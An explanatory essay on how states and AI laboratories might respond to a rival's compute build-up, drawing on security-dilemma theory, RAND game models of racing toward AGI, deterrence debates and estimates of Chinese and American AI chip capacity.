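# How to respond to a rival's AI compute build-up

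## The decision and its two possible errors

In AI policy, *compute* means the capacity to train and run AI systems, mainly specialised chips and the data centres and electricity they need. A compute build-up is a large addition to that capacity by one country or company. Rivals watch for build-ups because more compute usually allows stronger AI systems, or more copies of them at work, and because new capacity takes so long to build that it is hard to catch up after a late start. A government or AI laboratory that sees a rival building can expand its own capacity, try to slow the rival, negotiate, or carry on as planned. States faced a similar choice when their neighbours built battleships or deployed missiles, and most of the theory about how to respond comes from those cases. Very little published work applies that theory to chips, so applying it to compute means arguing by analogy.

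### What compute measures and what it misses

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the usual reason for counting chips rather than researchers or ideas. Chips are physical objects, so an outsider can detect them, count them and sometimes keep them from a buyer. A few firms also control key steps in making them. Algorithms and trained models are much harder to track because anyone who holds a copy can make another.

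AI chips have to be counted in a common unit because one chip can do several times the work of another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip most common in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

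This count tracks AI strength better when the gap is large. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for AI systems, varied with training compute across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, allowing separately for release date and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to lift a model from 50% right to about 69%. By the same formula, doubling the compute lifts it only to about 56%.

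Among the strongest models compute still accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance. Training compute at the top had grown almost 5,000-fold over the period, and nothing else had changed by anything like as much. Across the whole sample, though, compute explained only about a third of the variation. Models from the same developer differed enormously: after allowing for compute and release date, those at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. On these figures a rival with 30% more chips has no clear advantage in its next model, while a rival with ten times as many very probably does. (The sample ends in early 2025 and leans on one exam, though a repeat on a mathematics test came out much the same.)

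Algorithms also improve when the number of chips stays the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of a four- to fivefold yearly gain in compute efficiency for two families of Meta's LLaMA models, with error ranges from roughly no gain to tenfold. So a rival that buys no chips for a year may still have much better systems by the end of it.

Better algorithms may not let a poorer rival make up for missing hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs at 2023 compute levels to two changes: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both bring larger gains at larger scale. The reconstruction rests on extrapolation, but if it holds, algorithmic progress has mostly helped the developers who already had the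 most compute.

H100e is also a flawed unit because it relies on paper specifications and leaves out how fast a chip moves data between its memory and its processing units. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* treats that speed as essential to a fair comparison of Chinese and Western hardware. Leaving it out can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

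The strategic significance of a build-up also depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates research, training and inference (running a finished model for its users), and the same building can often switch between them. From outside, a million H100e training one new model may look identical to a million H100e answering customers' questions.

### Who makes the decision

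Governments mostly influence compute indirectly. They set budgets, subsidise factories, grant or delay permits for sites and power lines, and restrict exports. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by early 2024 the United States and the European Union had each put about $50 billion into subsidies for chipmaking. The United States had also banned sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. Both, like Britain, were investing in public computing facilities for AI, the only one of these measures that involves buying AI chips.

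Companies buy the compute, and the largest buyers are the *hyperscalers*, the few firms with very large fleets of data centres, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable systems, rent almost all of theirs, so they must decide how much capacity to contract for and how far ahead. Governments must decide how hard to push firms that already have plans.

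### Two ways to be wrong

A build-up is harmless here if the watcher would not be harmed by keeping its own plans unchanged. The new capacity might serve search engines, chatbots and drug research, for example. A build-up is dangerous if the rival means to use it for purposes such as cyberattacks or weapons design, or to gain a lead that it will exploit. The watcher usually has to choose a response before it knows which kind of build-up it faces.

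| | The build-up is harmless | The build-up is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The watcher expands** | False alarm: the rival takes fright and may build more, which starts a race | The watcher keeps pace, and the rival may give up the attempt |
| **The watcher keeps to its plan** | No race and no wasted money | Missed threat: the watcher falls behind and finds out late |

A false alarm looks like the less serious mistake. Richard Perle, an aide to the American senator Henry Jackson in the 1970s, argued that when in doubt the United States should build arms, because it would need them if the Soviets were aggressive and would lose only money if they were not. The argument is even more tempting for compute than for missiles, since the owner of a surplus data centre can rent it out.

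It leaves out the rival's reaction. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) held that a fast and severe response does more harm through lost cooperation on both sides and the added danger of needless arms races and wars than through the money spent on arms. AI may add another harm. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the resulting damage will grow as the systems become more capable.

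### The security dilemma and the failure to deter

The false alarm stems from the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis illustrates it with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a strong fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade, whether or not Britain wanted to. The British often overlooked this. But they were right that Germany's new navy was directed against Britain, so a real threat and a security dilemma can exist at the same time.

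A smaller case in the same article is closer to data centres because it concerns infrastructure. In 1903 a British army memorandum assessed a possible railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, while Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position, but this was still far better than letting Russia build alone. The memorandum therefore favoured the railway. Jervis points out that it omitted the possibility that neither side would build.

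*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes the error of missing a threat in its "World War II model", in which an aggressor underestimates the willingness of others to fight. Compromise is harmful in this model because the aggressor takes it as weakness. Jervis contrasts this with a "spiral model", in which two states exaggerate each other's hostility. Britain in the 1930s is the standard example of a missed threat. Its leaders had concluded from the First World War that misunderstanding breeds conflict, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis does not claim that either world war fits its model neatly, and he thinks the second would have happened even if both sides had read each other correctly.

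No response is safe in general, because the same response has opposite effects under the two models. If the watcher answers a build-up with a large expansion, a rival that was building out of fear has more to fear and builds faster. A rival that was building in the hope of an exploitable lead sees that lead shrink and become harder to get, which gives it a reason to stop. Restraint calms the frightened rival but encourages the ambitious one. In Jervis's view, the long argument between advocates of firmness and advocates of conciliation is therefore more about what a particular state wants than about theory.

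The rival's reactions do not settle that disagreement either. Jervis judges that the increasingly harsh measures the United States and Japan took against each other through the 1930s mostly revealed aims that were incompatible from the start, even though the exchange looked like a spiral. He advises looking for policies that will not fail disastrously if the guess about intentions is wrong, which means combining firmness with reassurance. He adds that neither politicians nor scholars had fully worked out how to do this.

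### What makes compute harder to read

Compute brings three difficulties of its own. One is that capacity arrives in blocks, as when a whole data centre comes into use at once, so growth can differ sharply from one quarter to the next. Shipments can jump too. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

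Intentions are unclear in every arms race, but one of the better clues is whether what a rival builds has commercial value. Jervis observed that states grow more alarmed when a neighbour builds transport links with no commercial value, since only a military purpose can explain them. Nearly every large data centre has commercial value, so this clue rarely helps with compute. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated, and often so alike in function, that telling them apart would require intrusive access to a state's military and economic secrets.

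Private ownership makes it harder to judge both the rival's build-up and the watcher's own position. The rival's build-up may consist of a dozen company decisions that no official ordered, made to serve paying customers, though its government might still be able to turn that capacity to strategic use later. The watcher's own firms may be about to build as much or more for their own reasons, and the watcher should take their plans into account before committing public money.

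Analysts dispute even the word "race" for the United States and China. The essays in the volume by Kreps and colleagues share no single definition, and the editors cite Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, who count five separate races between the two countries. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) denies that all states are running in one race but calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for these two.

### State A and State B

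In an invented example, State B adds 0.1 million H100e in three quarters out of four and 0.9 million in the fourth, an average of 0.3 million a quarter. State A can see roughly how much B adds and must decide how to respond. The numbers are plausible. Epoch AI has estimated one real site, the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at roughly 700,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million in early 2026.

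State A can make either error with these figures. If it projects a quiet quarter over a full year, State B seems to be adding 0.4 million H100e a year, which is little cause for worry. If it projects the quarter with the block, the figure is 3.6 million, nine times as high. The true rate is 1.2 million. An official who sees the block for the first time does not know whether it marks a new pace or will be followed by three quiet quarters, or whether State B's government was involved. If State A responds by ordering 0.9 million H100e of its own, State B will soon see a similar block and have reason to worry.

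State A does best to begin by estimating how much a lead for State B would harm it, because that determines how long it can safely wait. In Jervis's account, American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. A state with such a margin need not act on the first ambiguous sign. State A then has to measure how much compute State B has really added, judge what State B probably intends, and work out what private firms in both countries will build regardless of government action. Only then can it sensibly choose whether to respond to a running average of State B's growth or only when some measure crosses a set level. Finally, it has to decide what to tell State B about the conditions under which its plan would change. A laboratory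 goes through the same steps when planning its own purchases.

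## Deciding how much a rival's lead would cost

A response to State B's build-up is worth no more to State A than the loss it prevents. If a lead of 10 or 20% brings little advantage, State A can leave most blocks unanswered, even when it knows they are real and State B means to compete. People who agree about State B's chips and aims can still disagree about the response if they value the lead differently.

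### Three shapes of payoff

The harm from a rival's lead depends on how advantage varies with relative compute. In a *proportional* contest, each side's advantage matches its share of the compute, roughly as two firms selling AI services might divide a market. In a *winner-take-most* contest, a small lead brings most of the advantage, as when the first firm to set a technical standard keeps the customers. The advantage can also *level off once both sides have enough* compute. Nuclear missiles are the usual example, since more of them add little once each side can destroy the other even after a first strike.

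An invented example shows how much these shapes differ. State A and State B each have 6 million H100e, and 100 points of advantage are at stake. State B then brings one of its blocks of 0.9 million H100e into use, which gives it 15% more compute than State A. State A's share of the points is a^k / (a^k + b^k), where a and b are the two sides' compute and k is how strongly the contest magnifies a lead. The contest is proportional when k is 1 and winner-take-most when k is 10. In the level case, 5 million H100e is enough, and both sides have more than that.

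| Shape of payoff | State A's points before the block | After the block | Regained by matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (k = 1) | 50 | 46.5 | 3.5 |
| Winner-take-most (k = 10) | 50 | 19.8 | 30.2 |
| Level above 5 million H100e | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If a matching block costs State A the equivalent of 5 points, matching is worthwhile only in the winner-take-most contest, and only if State B does not respond with another block. In the level contest, State A should spend whatever it takes to reach 5 million H100e, protect that capacity, and then stop.

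In the last column, matching State B's block regains as many points as State A would have gained by building the same block first, so State B's move has not made a block more valuable to State A. If a block is worth 30 points now, it was worth the same last quarter, and State A's plan was already too small. State B's block is a reason to change the plan only if it has some other effect, such as showing that State B will build more than anyone expected or bringing about a danger that State A had been holding back to avoid.

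Winner-take-most contests also produce the most wasteful races. Suppose both sides start from nothing and choose their spending at the same time. By the same formula, each does best to spend k/4 of the prize's value. That is a quarter when k is 1 and half when k is 2, so at k = 2 their combined spending equals the full value of the prize. When k is above 2, there is no fixed level of spending in the model that both sides would stick to.

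A government may face several of these shapes at once. A July 2026 paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, lists five races: to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), to turn AI into military power, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global market in AI systems, and to manage its risks. In economic adoption, the loss looks roughly proportional to the delay. A country that adopts AI a year late loses a year's gains, but it can still catch up even if its rival succeeds. The strongest winner-take-most claims concern AGI, usually defined as AI that can do most valuable mental work at least as well as people.

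Competition over raw model quality is not currently winner-take-most. Based on the exam results of Mertens and colleagues, 15% more training compute would raise a model's score from 50% to only about 51%. A 15% lead would be decisive only if some further mechanism turned a small difference between models into a large difference in power.

### RAND's model of acceleration

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the problem to a game between two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which is faster because it moves resources away from reducing risks. In the game, exactly one country develops AGI.

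The country that gets the technology first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B, since it can still adopt the technology later. (These letters do not refer to State A and State B.) If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, between zero and one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs also fall by c, the expected harm from misuse, loss of control of the AI, or conflict between great powers.

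Suppose both follow the baseline, so that each expects the average of A and B. A country that switches to acceleration raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The extra chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the switch costs c. Acceleration therefore pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The RAND paper gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the condition. Suppose A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 5. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 60 = 12, well above c. The expected payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first in each cell.

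| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 70, 70 | 53, 77 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 77, 53 | 65, 65 |

Whatever the other does, each country does better by accelerating, so both accelerate and end with 65 each, when they could have had 70 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than mutual restraint would.

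If the second country shares more of the benefits, so that B rises to 80, the gain from accelerating falls to 4, which is less than the cost. Each country gets 90 if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone gets 89, so restraint is now stable. A race is also stable, because a country that expects the other to accelerate does better by accelerating too, and both then end with 85. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, since the countries' interests no longer conflict and each needs only to be confident that the other will hold back.

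In both cases, a state's best response to a rival's acceleration is to accelerate too. Once one country has accelerated, both will lose c whatever the other does, so the other can gain its 4 or 12 points without adding to the danger. A rival's acceleration therefore raises the incentive to accelerate by exactly c. This is the second kind of reason described above for changing a plan, because State A was holding back to avoid a danger that State B has brought about anyway.

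That result assumes that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the risk. Abraham and colleagues list this among the simplifications that could alter the game, and it is the one that matters most to a government deciding whether to match a rival. If the second country's acceleration causes a further loss d, matching is worthwhile only when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than d. Two hurried programmes are plausibly more dangerous than one, because either might lose control of its system or let it be stolen.

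A block of compute enters the model through x. If State B's new data centre reduces State A's chance of being first only from 50% to 45%, the gain at stake with the original payoffs is 0.05 × 60 = 3, which is below the cost of c = 5. But buying chips does not count as acceleration in the model. A country could add a data centre and keep all its safety work, improving its odds at a much smaller c. Its rival would see the data centre but could not easily see the safety work, so it may assume that work had been cut and cut its own.

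Some of the model's other assumptions also favour racing. If latecomers could copy the leader cheaply enough to make B larger than A, acceleration would never be worthwhile. The two countries may also want different things. The paper cites evidence that the United States concentrates on developing the strongest models, while China may care more about using them widely. The model also assumes that both sides know the payoffs and judge them alike. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, whom the paper cites, have studied how changes in what rivals know can encourage cooperation.

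### What repetition changes

Countries review their plans every year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat. In each round, there is a probability p that no one develops AGI, in which case the countries collect ordinary returns from their existing AI and play again. If someone does develop it, the game ends with the payoffs already described.

Some of the theory of repeated games applies here. If a prisoner's dilemma lasts for a known number of rounds, players have no reason to show restraint in the last round, because nobody can punish them afterwards. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the players do not know when the game will end and care enough about the future, the threat of later punishment can sustain restraint.

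The RAND paper analyzes the harshest such threat, called a grim trigger. Both countries follow the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate in every later round. The calculation here keeps the original invented figures and adds returns for each round without AGI: 2 to each country if both hold back, 1 to each if both accelerate, and 3 to a country that accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, permanent restraint is worth 88 and betrayal 77. At a 50% chance, betrayal is worth slightly more than restraint, 73 against 72.

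Restraint therefore depends on how close both sides think AGI is. A country that accelerates when AGI seems distant gives up many rounds of higher returns for a slightly better chance of reaching it first. When AGI seems near, there may be no later rounds in which to punish a country for accelerating. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI arriving stays constant, but concede that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, a bargain that is stable this year could fail later even if neither side's aims change.

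Restraint also requires that two countries earn more in the meantime if both hold back than if both accelerate. This is far from certain with compute, because firms that accelerate may earn more from customers. And the threat works only if each side can tell when the other has broken the bargain. A decision to spend less on safety is harder to detect than a data centre under construction, which is fairly easy to see.

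Another RAND model, from Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, with the United States and China as the players, but its results are less hopeful. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each country sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and destabilising "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete.

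Repeated interaction makes restraint possible in the model by Abraham and colleagues but strengthens competition in Root's, because countries can harm each other in different ways. In the first model, the worst thing a country can do to its rival is to hurry, which harms both. In Root's, countries can damage each other's programmes directly, and a country that doesn't respond to sabotage may be too weak to retaliate in a later round. Shared danger offers a way out of competition in both models. When Root adds accumulating risks such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that pursues the wrong goals, conditions for cooperation against proliferation can appear.

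Both models start with the value each government places on a lead and show what follows from it. They don't measure how much a lead is worth, which is disputed.

### Would a lead be decisive?

The argument that a small lead could be decisive relies on AI taking over AI research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lays out the steps. One side automates its research first. Its systems then improve the next generation, which improves the one after that, so a small initial lead grows quickly. Chip production and algorithms could both still improve by many orders of magnitude, so this process has a lot of room to continue. The leader uses its better systems to hinder its rivals' AI work and to build an economic, industrial and finally military advantage that no one can challenge. In the earlier example, automated research would raise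 k from near 1 towards 10.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* but do not recommend matching every block. They expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the effort preventively. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each side refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt, so in principle neither needs the larger stock of chips.

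RAND researchers have objected strongly to the theory. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the proposal, and a later essay by a RAND researcher, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, makes the central objection that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China can carry it out without using nuclear weapons. A defender of the theory can reply that sabotage also includes covert operations to spoil a training run, which need no missiles and are hard to trace, so the victim may not know whom to punish. But a spoiled run sets a state back by weeks or months, and a state that believed the prize was permanent dominance would start again, so sabotage may be better at delaying a rival than at deterring one.

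The political scientist James Fearon disputes the last step of the argument, that economic and technical superiority becomes military dominance. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he contends that AGI would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, because it would allow neither a first strike that reliably destroyed a well-prepared opponent's weapons nor a perfect defence against them. Both tasks are enormously complex, and no one could test a solution under real conditions. The defender can also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional forces could therefore not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

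If Fearon is right, the survival of a state with secure nuclear forces depends on its own capabilities rather than on whether a rival is ahead, and much of the supposed harm from a rival's lead disappears. The remaining harm could still be large, because a leader might take most of the world market, set technical standards, or get its way in disputes that are not worth a nuclear war. The argument also doesn't cover laboratories, or states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups to make weapons of mass destruction and to undermine societies from within, and matching a rival's data centres would not reduce either danger.

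Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same volume, raises the main difficulty for Fearon's view, which is that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it may attack even if no such power is possible. Fearon's argument can survive this objection, but the objection changes how a government should apply it. If the danger comes from a mistaken belief, then keeping nuclear forces visibly secure, and explaining why they are secure, should reduce it more cheaply than matching the rival's stock of chips.

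*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build artificial superintelligence is more dangerous the greater the military advantage it would bring. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, the premises of those who want to race: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and put survival first. On these premises, a rival that expects to lose the race has every reason to go to war to prevent that. A hurried developer could also lose control of a system powerful enough to decide a war, and whoever did control it would hold a power that liberal democracy might not survive.

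State B may race even if State A does not, leaving State A to bear the risks without a share of the prize. The RAND game supports this concern, since acceleration is always the best response to acceleration there, but that result depends on the second racer adding no danger. If a second racer makes war or loss of control appreciably more likely, Katzke and Futerman have the stronger argument, and this is also the case where a lead matters most.

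State A can act before this dispute is settled by weighting each possibility by its probability. In the earlier example, suppose it puts a 20% chance on winner-take-most, 50% on proportional and 30% on level. Matching State B's block is then worth 0.2 × 30.2 + 0.5 × 3.5, or about 7.8 points, against a cost of 5. More than three quarters of that value comes from winner-take-most, the possibility State A thinks least likely, so a modest probability of a decisive lead can justify a lot of building.

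The same estimate should include the danger that Katzke and Futerman identify. In the winner-take-most case, matching does State A more harm than good if the added risk of war or disaster lowers its expected outcome by more than about 14 points. Racing will nearly always look better in an estimate that includes a small chance of total defeat but leaves out a similar chance of catastrophe from the race.

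### What belief in a decisive lead does

State A's estimate can also affect its safety directly, because leaders who think a lead is decisive are more willing to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines when a state might use force to stop its position from declining. It considers four factors, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. The pressure to attack is lower if AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, because a state that is behind believes it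 has time to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Across three scenarios, they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. On their account, a leader that already has AGI and sees a rival about to get it is more tempted to attack than the desperate laggard people usually fear. State A would then be in most danger if it had fallen behind and was about to draw level, which calculations about matching a rival's build-up usually miss.

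*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which similar beliefs affected participants' advice on how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. The exercise is weak evidence of how real leaders would behave, but it suggests that an untested assumption about payoffs can determine the response before anyone has looked closely at the rival.

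RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* considers how states might respond to a rival close to winning the race to AGI. It notes that uncertainty about AGI may strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but may also make leaders unwilling to take great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Sarah Kreps, in a volume with colleagues, thinks a long period of ambiguity is the greater danger and that a faster, more open race might give both sides more settled expectations. That would help only if the race were open, and the pressure to win gives each side a reason to hide its progress.

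### Alternatives to matching

In the RAND game, the reward for accelerating depends on A − B. This suggests that, besides building, State A can reduce that reward by making second place more bearable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something close to this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. Their aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

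For compute, resilience could mean several protected data centres with spare capacity instead of one very large site. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash favour this dispersal because it makes an attack less likely to succeed. It costs money and may slow training, since chips in one place exchange data more easily. But State A can begin without knowing what State B intends, and protecting its data centres better does not threaten other states. The objection that no state can withstand a decisive advantage is fair if a leader could disarm its rivals almost at once, but it is much weaker if the advantage takes years to build up, because countermeasures then have time to work.

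Second place also becomes more bearable if the leader shares some of the benefits. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller includes technology-sharing agreements and greater openness among the ways to make a rival prefer peace to attack. In the invented game, raising B from 40 to 80 was enough to make restraint stable. This is difficult because the eventual leader must promise to share before it knows it will lead, and its rival must believe it will keep the promise.

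State A can also try to restrict State B's supply of chips. American governments have used export controls and limits on investment to do this. In the game, a restriction raises State A's chance of being first if State B accelerates, so State A has less to gain by matching. State A can do this without building a new data centre or cutting safety work.

Export controls work only while State B depends on suppliers whom State A can influence, and they do nothing about chips already installed. They also give State B a strong reason to make its own chips, so delaying it now may leave State A with less influence later. The controls affect hospitals and search engines as well as weapons laboratories, and if State B was building mainly out of fear, they confirm that fear. They are therefore a poor choice when the alarm may be false. They suit a government that already has good reason to think the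 rival is hostile and its lead would be harmful, and that needs time more than additional chips.

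## Measuring a build-up that comes in blocks

State A also has to find out how much compute State B has and how much more is coming. For China and the United States, the answer depends heavily on what the analyst counts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and found over 24 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, measured by electrical power. Its figure for the United States at the end of 2026 is 56 GW, so on this measure China has 43% of the American total. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

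Two other measures fall in between. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. SemiAnalysis data in UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* put the 2026 capital spending of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at about $100 billion. NDTV Profit's *China Readying $295-Billion Blueprint To Power National AI Grid* puts the figure for the big American technology companies at over $700 billion.

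| Measure | China | United States | China relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity | 24 GW | 56 GW | 43% |
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | about 10% | 72% | about 14% |
| Capital spending by large technology firms, 2026 | about $100 billion | over $700 billion | about 14% |
| 2026 output of the leading chip designer | 0.88 million H100e | 23 million H100e | under 4% |

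All four can be right at once. The 24 GW covers every kind of data centre, including those that run websites and payroll systems, and SemiAnalysis has not yet separated out the AI sites. The last row compares one year's output from two companies, so it leaves out China's imports, its other chip designers and everything installed earlier. Nvidia's output also goes to buyers worldwide.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the 24 GW must serve ordinary computing or stand empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia runs 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts (MW). At that rate, 24 GW would hold about 11 million H100e. Epoch AI's other estimates imply that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, and Huawei's 2026 output would add less than a million. A government that measured AI strength in gigawatts would therefore badly overestimate China's.

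### From announcement to running chips

Announcements come before working capacity, often by years. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek plans a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can make. Each chip performs about half as many operations as an H100, so the order comes to about 80,000 H100e. It is also at least half of Epoch AI's central estimate of 320,000 chips of this type for all customers in 2026, so an analyst who adds up announcements may count the same chips several times.

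Announcements also miss companies that don't need to announce anything. ByteDance, the largest tenant of Chinese data centres, is private, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned AI clusters through 2030 but left out China because it had too little information. It treats its figures for existing Chinese systems as a lower bound.

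Permits and cleared land are better evidence, because someone has started to commit money, but it is still hard to infer a project's size or purpose from them. Developing Telecoms, citing Reuters, reports that at least 7,000 data centres were licensed in China between 2022 and June 2025, but that total doesn't show how many will ever hold AI chips. At Horinger, workers began clearing three zones in October 2023. An analyst measuring cleared land that year would have counted all three, but only two later received the heavy cooling equipment that AI chips need.

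A power connection is a strong signal in the United States because connections are hard to get, and a site that has one has cleared one of the main obstacles. Some American utilities tell data centres that a connection will take years, according to The Business Times' *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk*. The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* quotes an International Energy Agency figure of four to eight years to build a transmission line in advanced economies.

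The same indicator is much weaker in China, where power seldom determines whether a site opens. The country added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025. Some projects in Inner Mongolia can also connect directly to their own power plants, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben*, a Hungarian account of a Financial Times report. Grid records may therefore miss part of their supply.

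Power figures also overstate the compute of inefficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performs nearly twice as many operations as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 but draws about four times the power, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* The investment bank Goldman Sachs, quoted by UDN, reports a larger gap, with Chinese chips delivering 10–30% as much compute per unit of power as imported ones. By that estimate, a gigawatt of Chinese chips would provide as much compute as 100–300 MW of imported chips.

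Chip production is a more direct measure of compute, provided the analyst looks at the scarcest component. SemiAnalysis once calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend processors a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Most of the difference arises because the first figure counts only processors, while a finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type of memory that is in short supply in China.

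Epoch AI therefore based its estimate on where the memory comes from. For 2026, it expects 750,000 chips with a slower memory that China makes in quantity, 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. About a third of these chips depend on old stocks or smuggling. The total is nearly double the 800,000 chips of 2025, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile in 2026. Extending the doubling into later years would therefore probably overestimate Huawei's output. With Chinese HBM alone, that output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

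Import figures have a similar problem, because chips that are licensed for sale may not be delivered. The United States licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in 2026, and Chinese firms placed orders. Tom's Hardware later reported that not one had shipped, because Washington required buyers to use the chips only inside China while Beijing told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Counting licences would have shown a large build-up even though no chips had been delivered.

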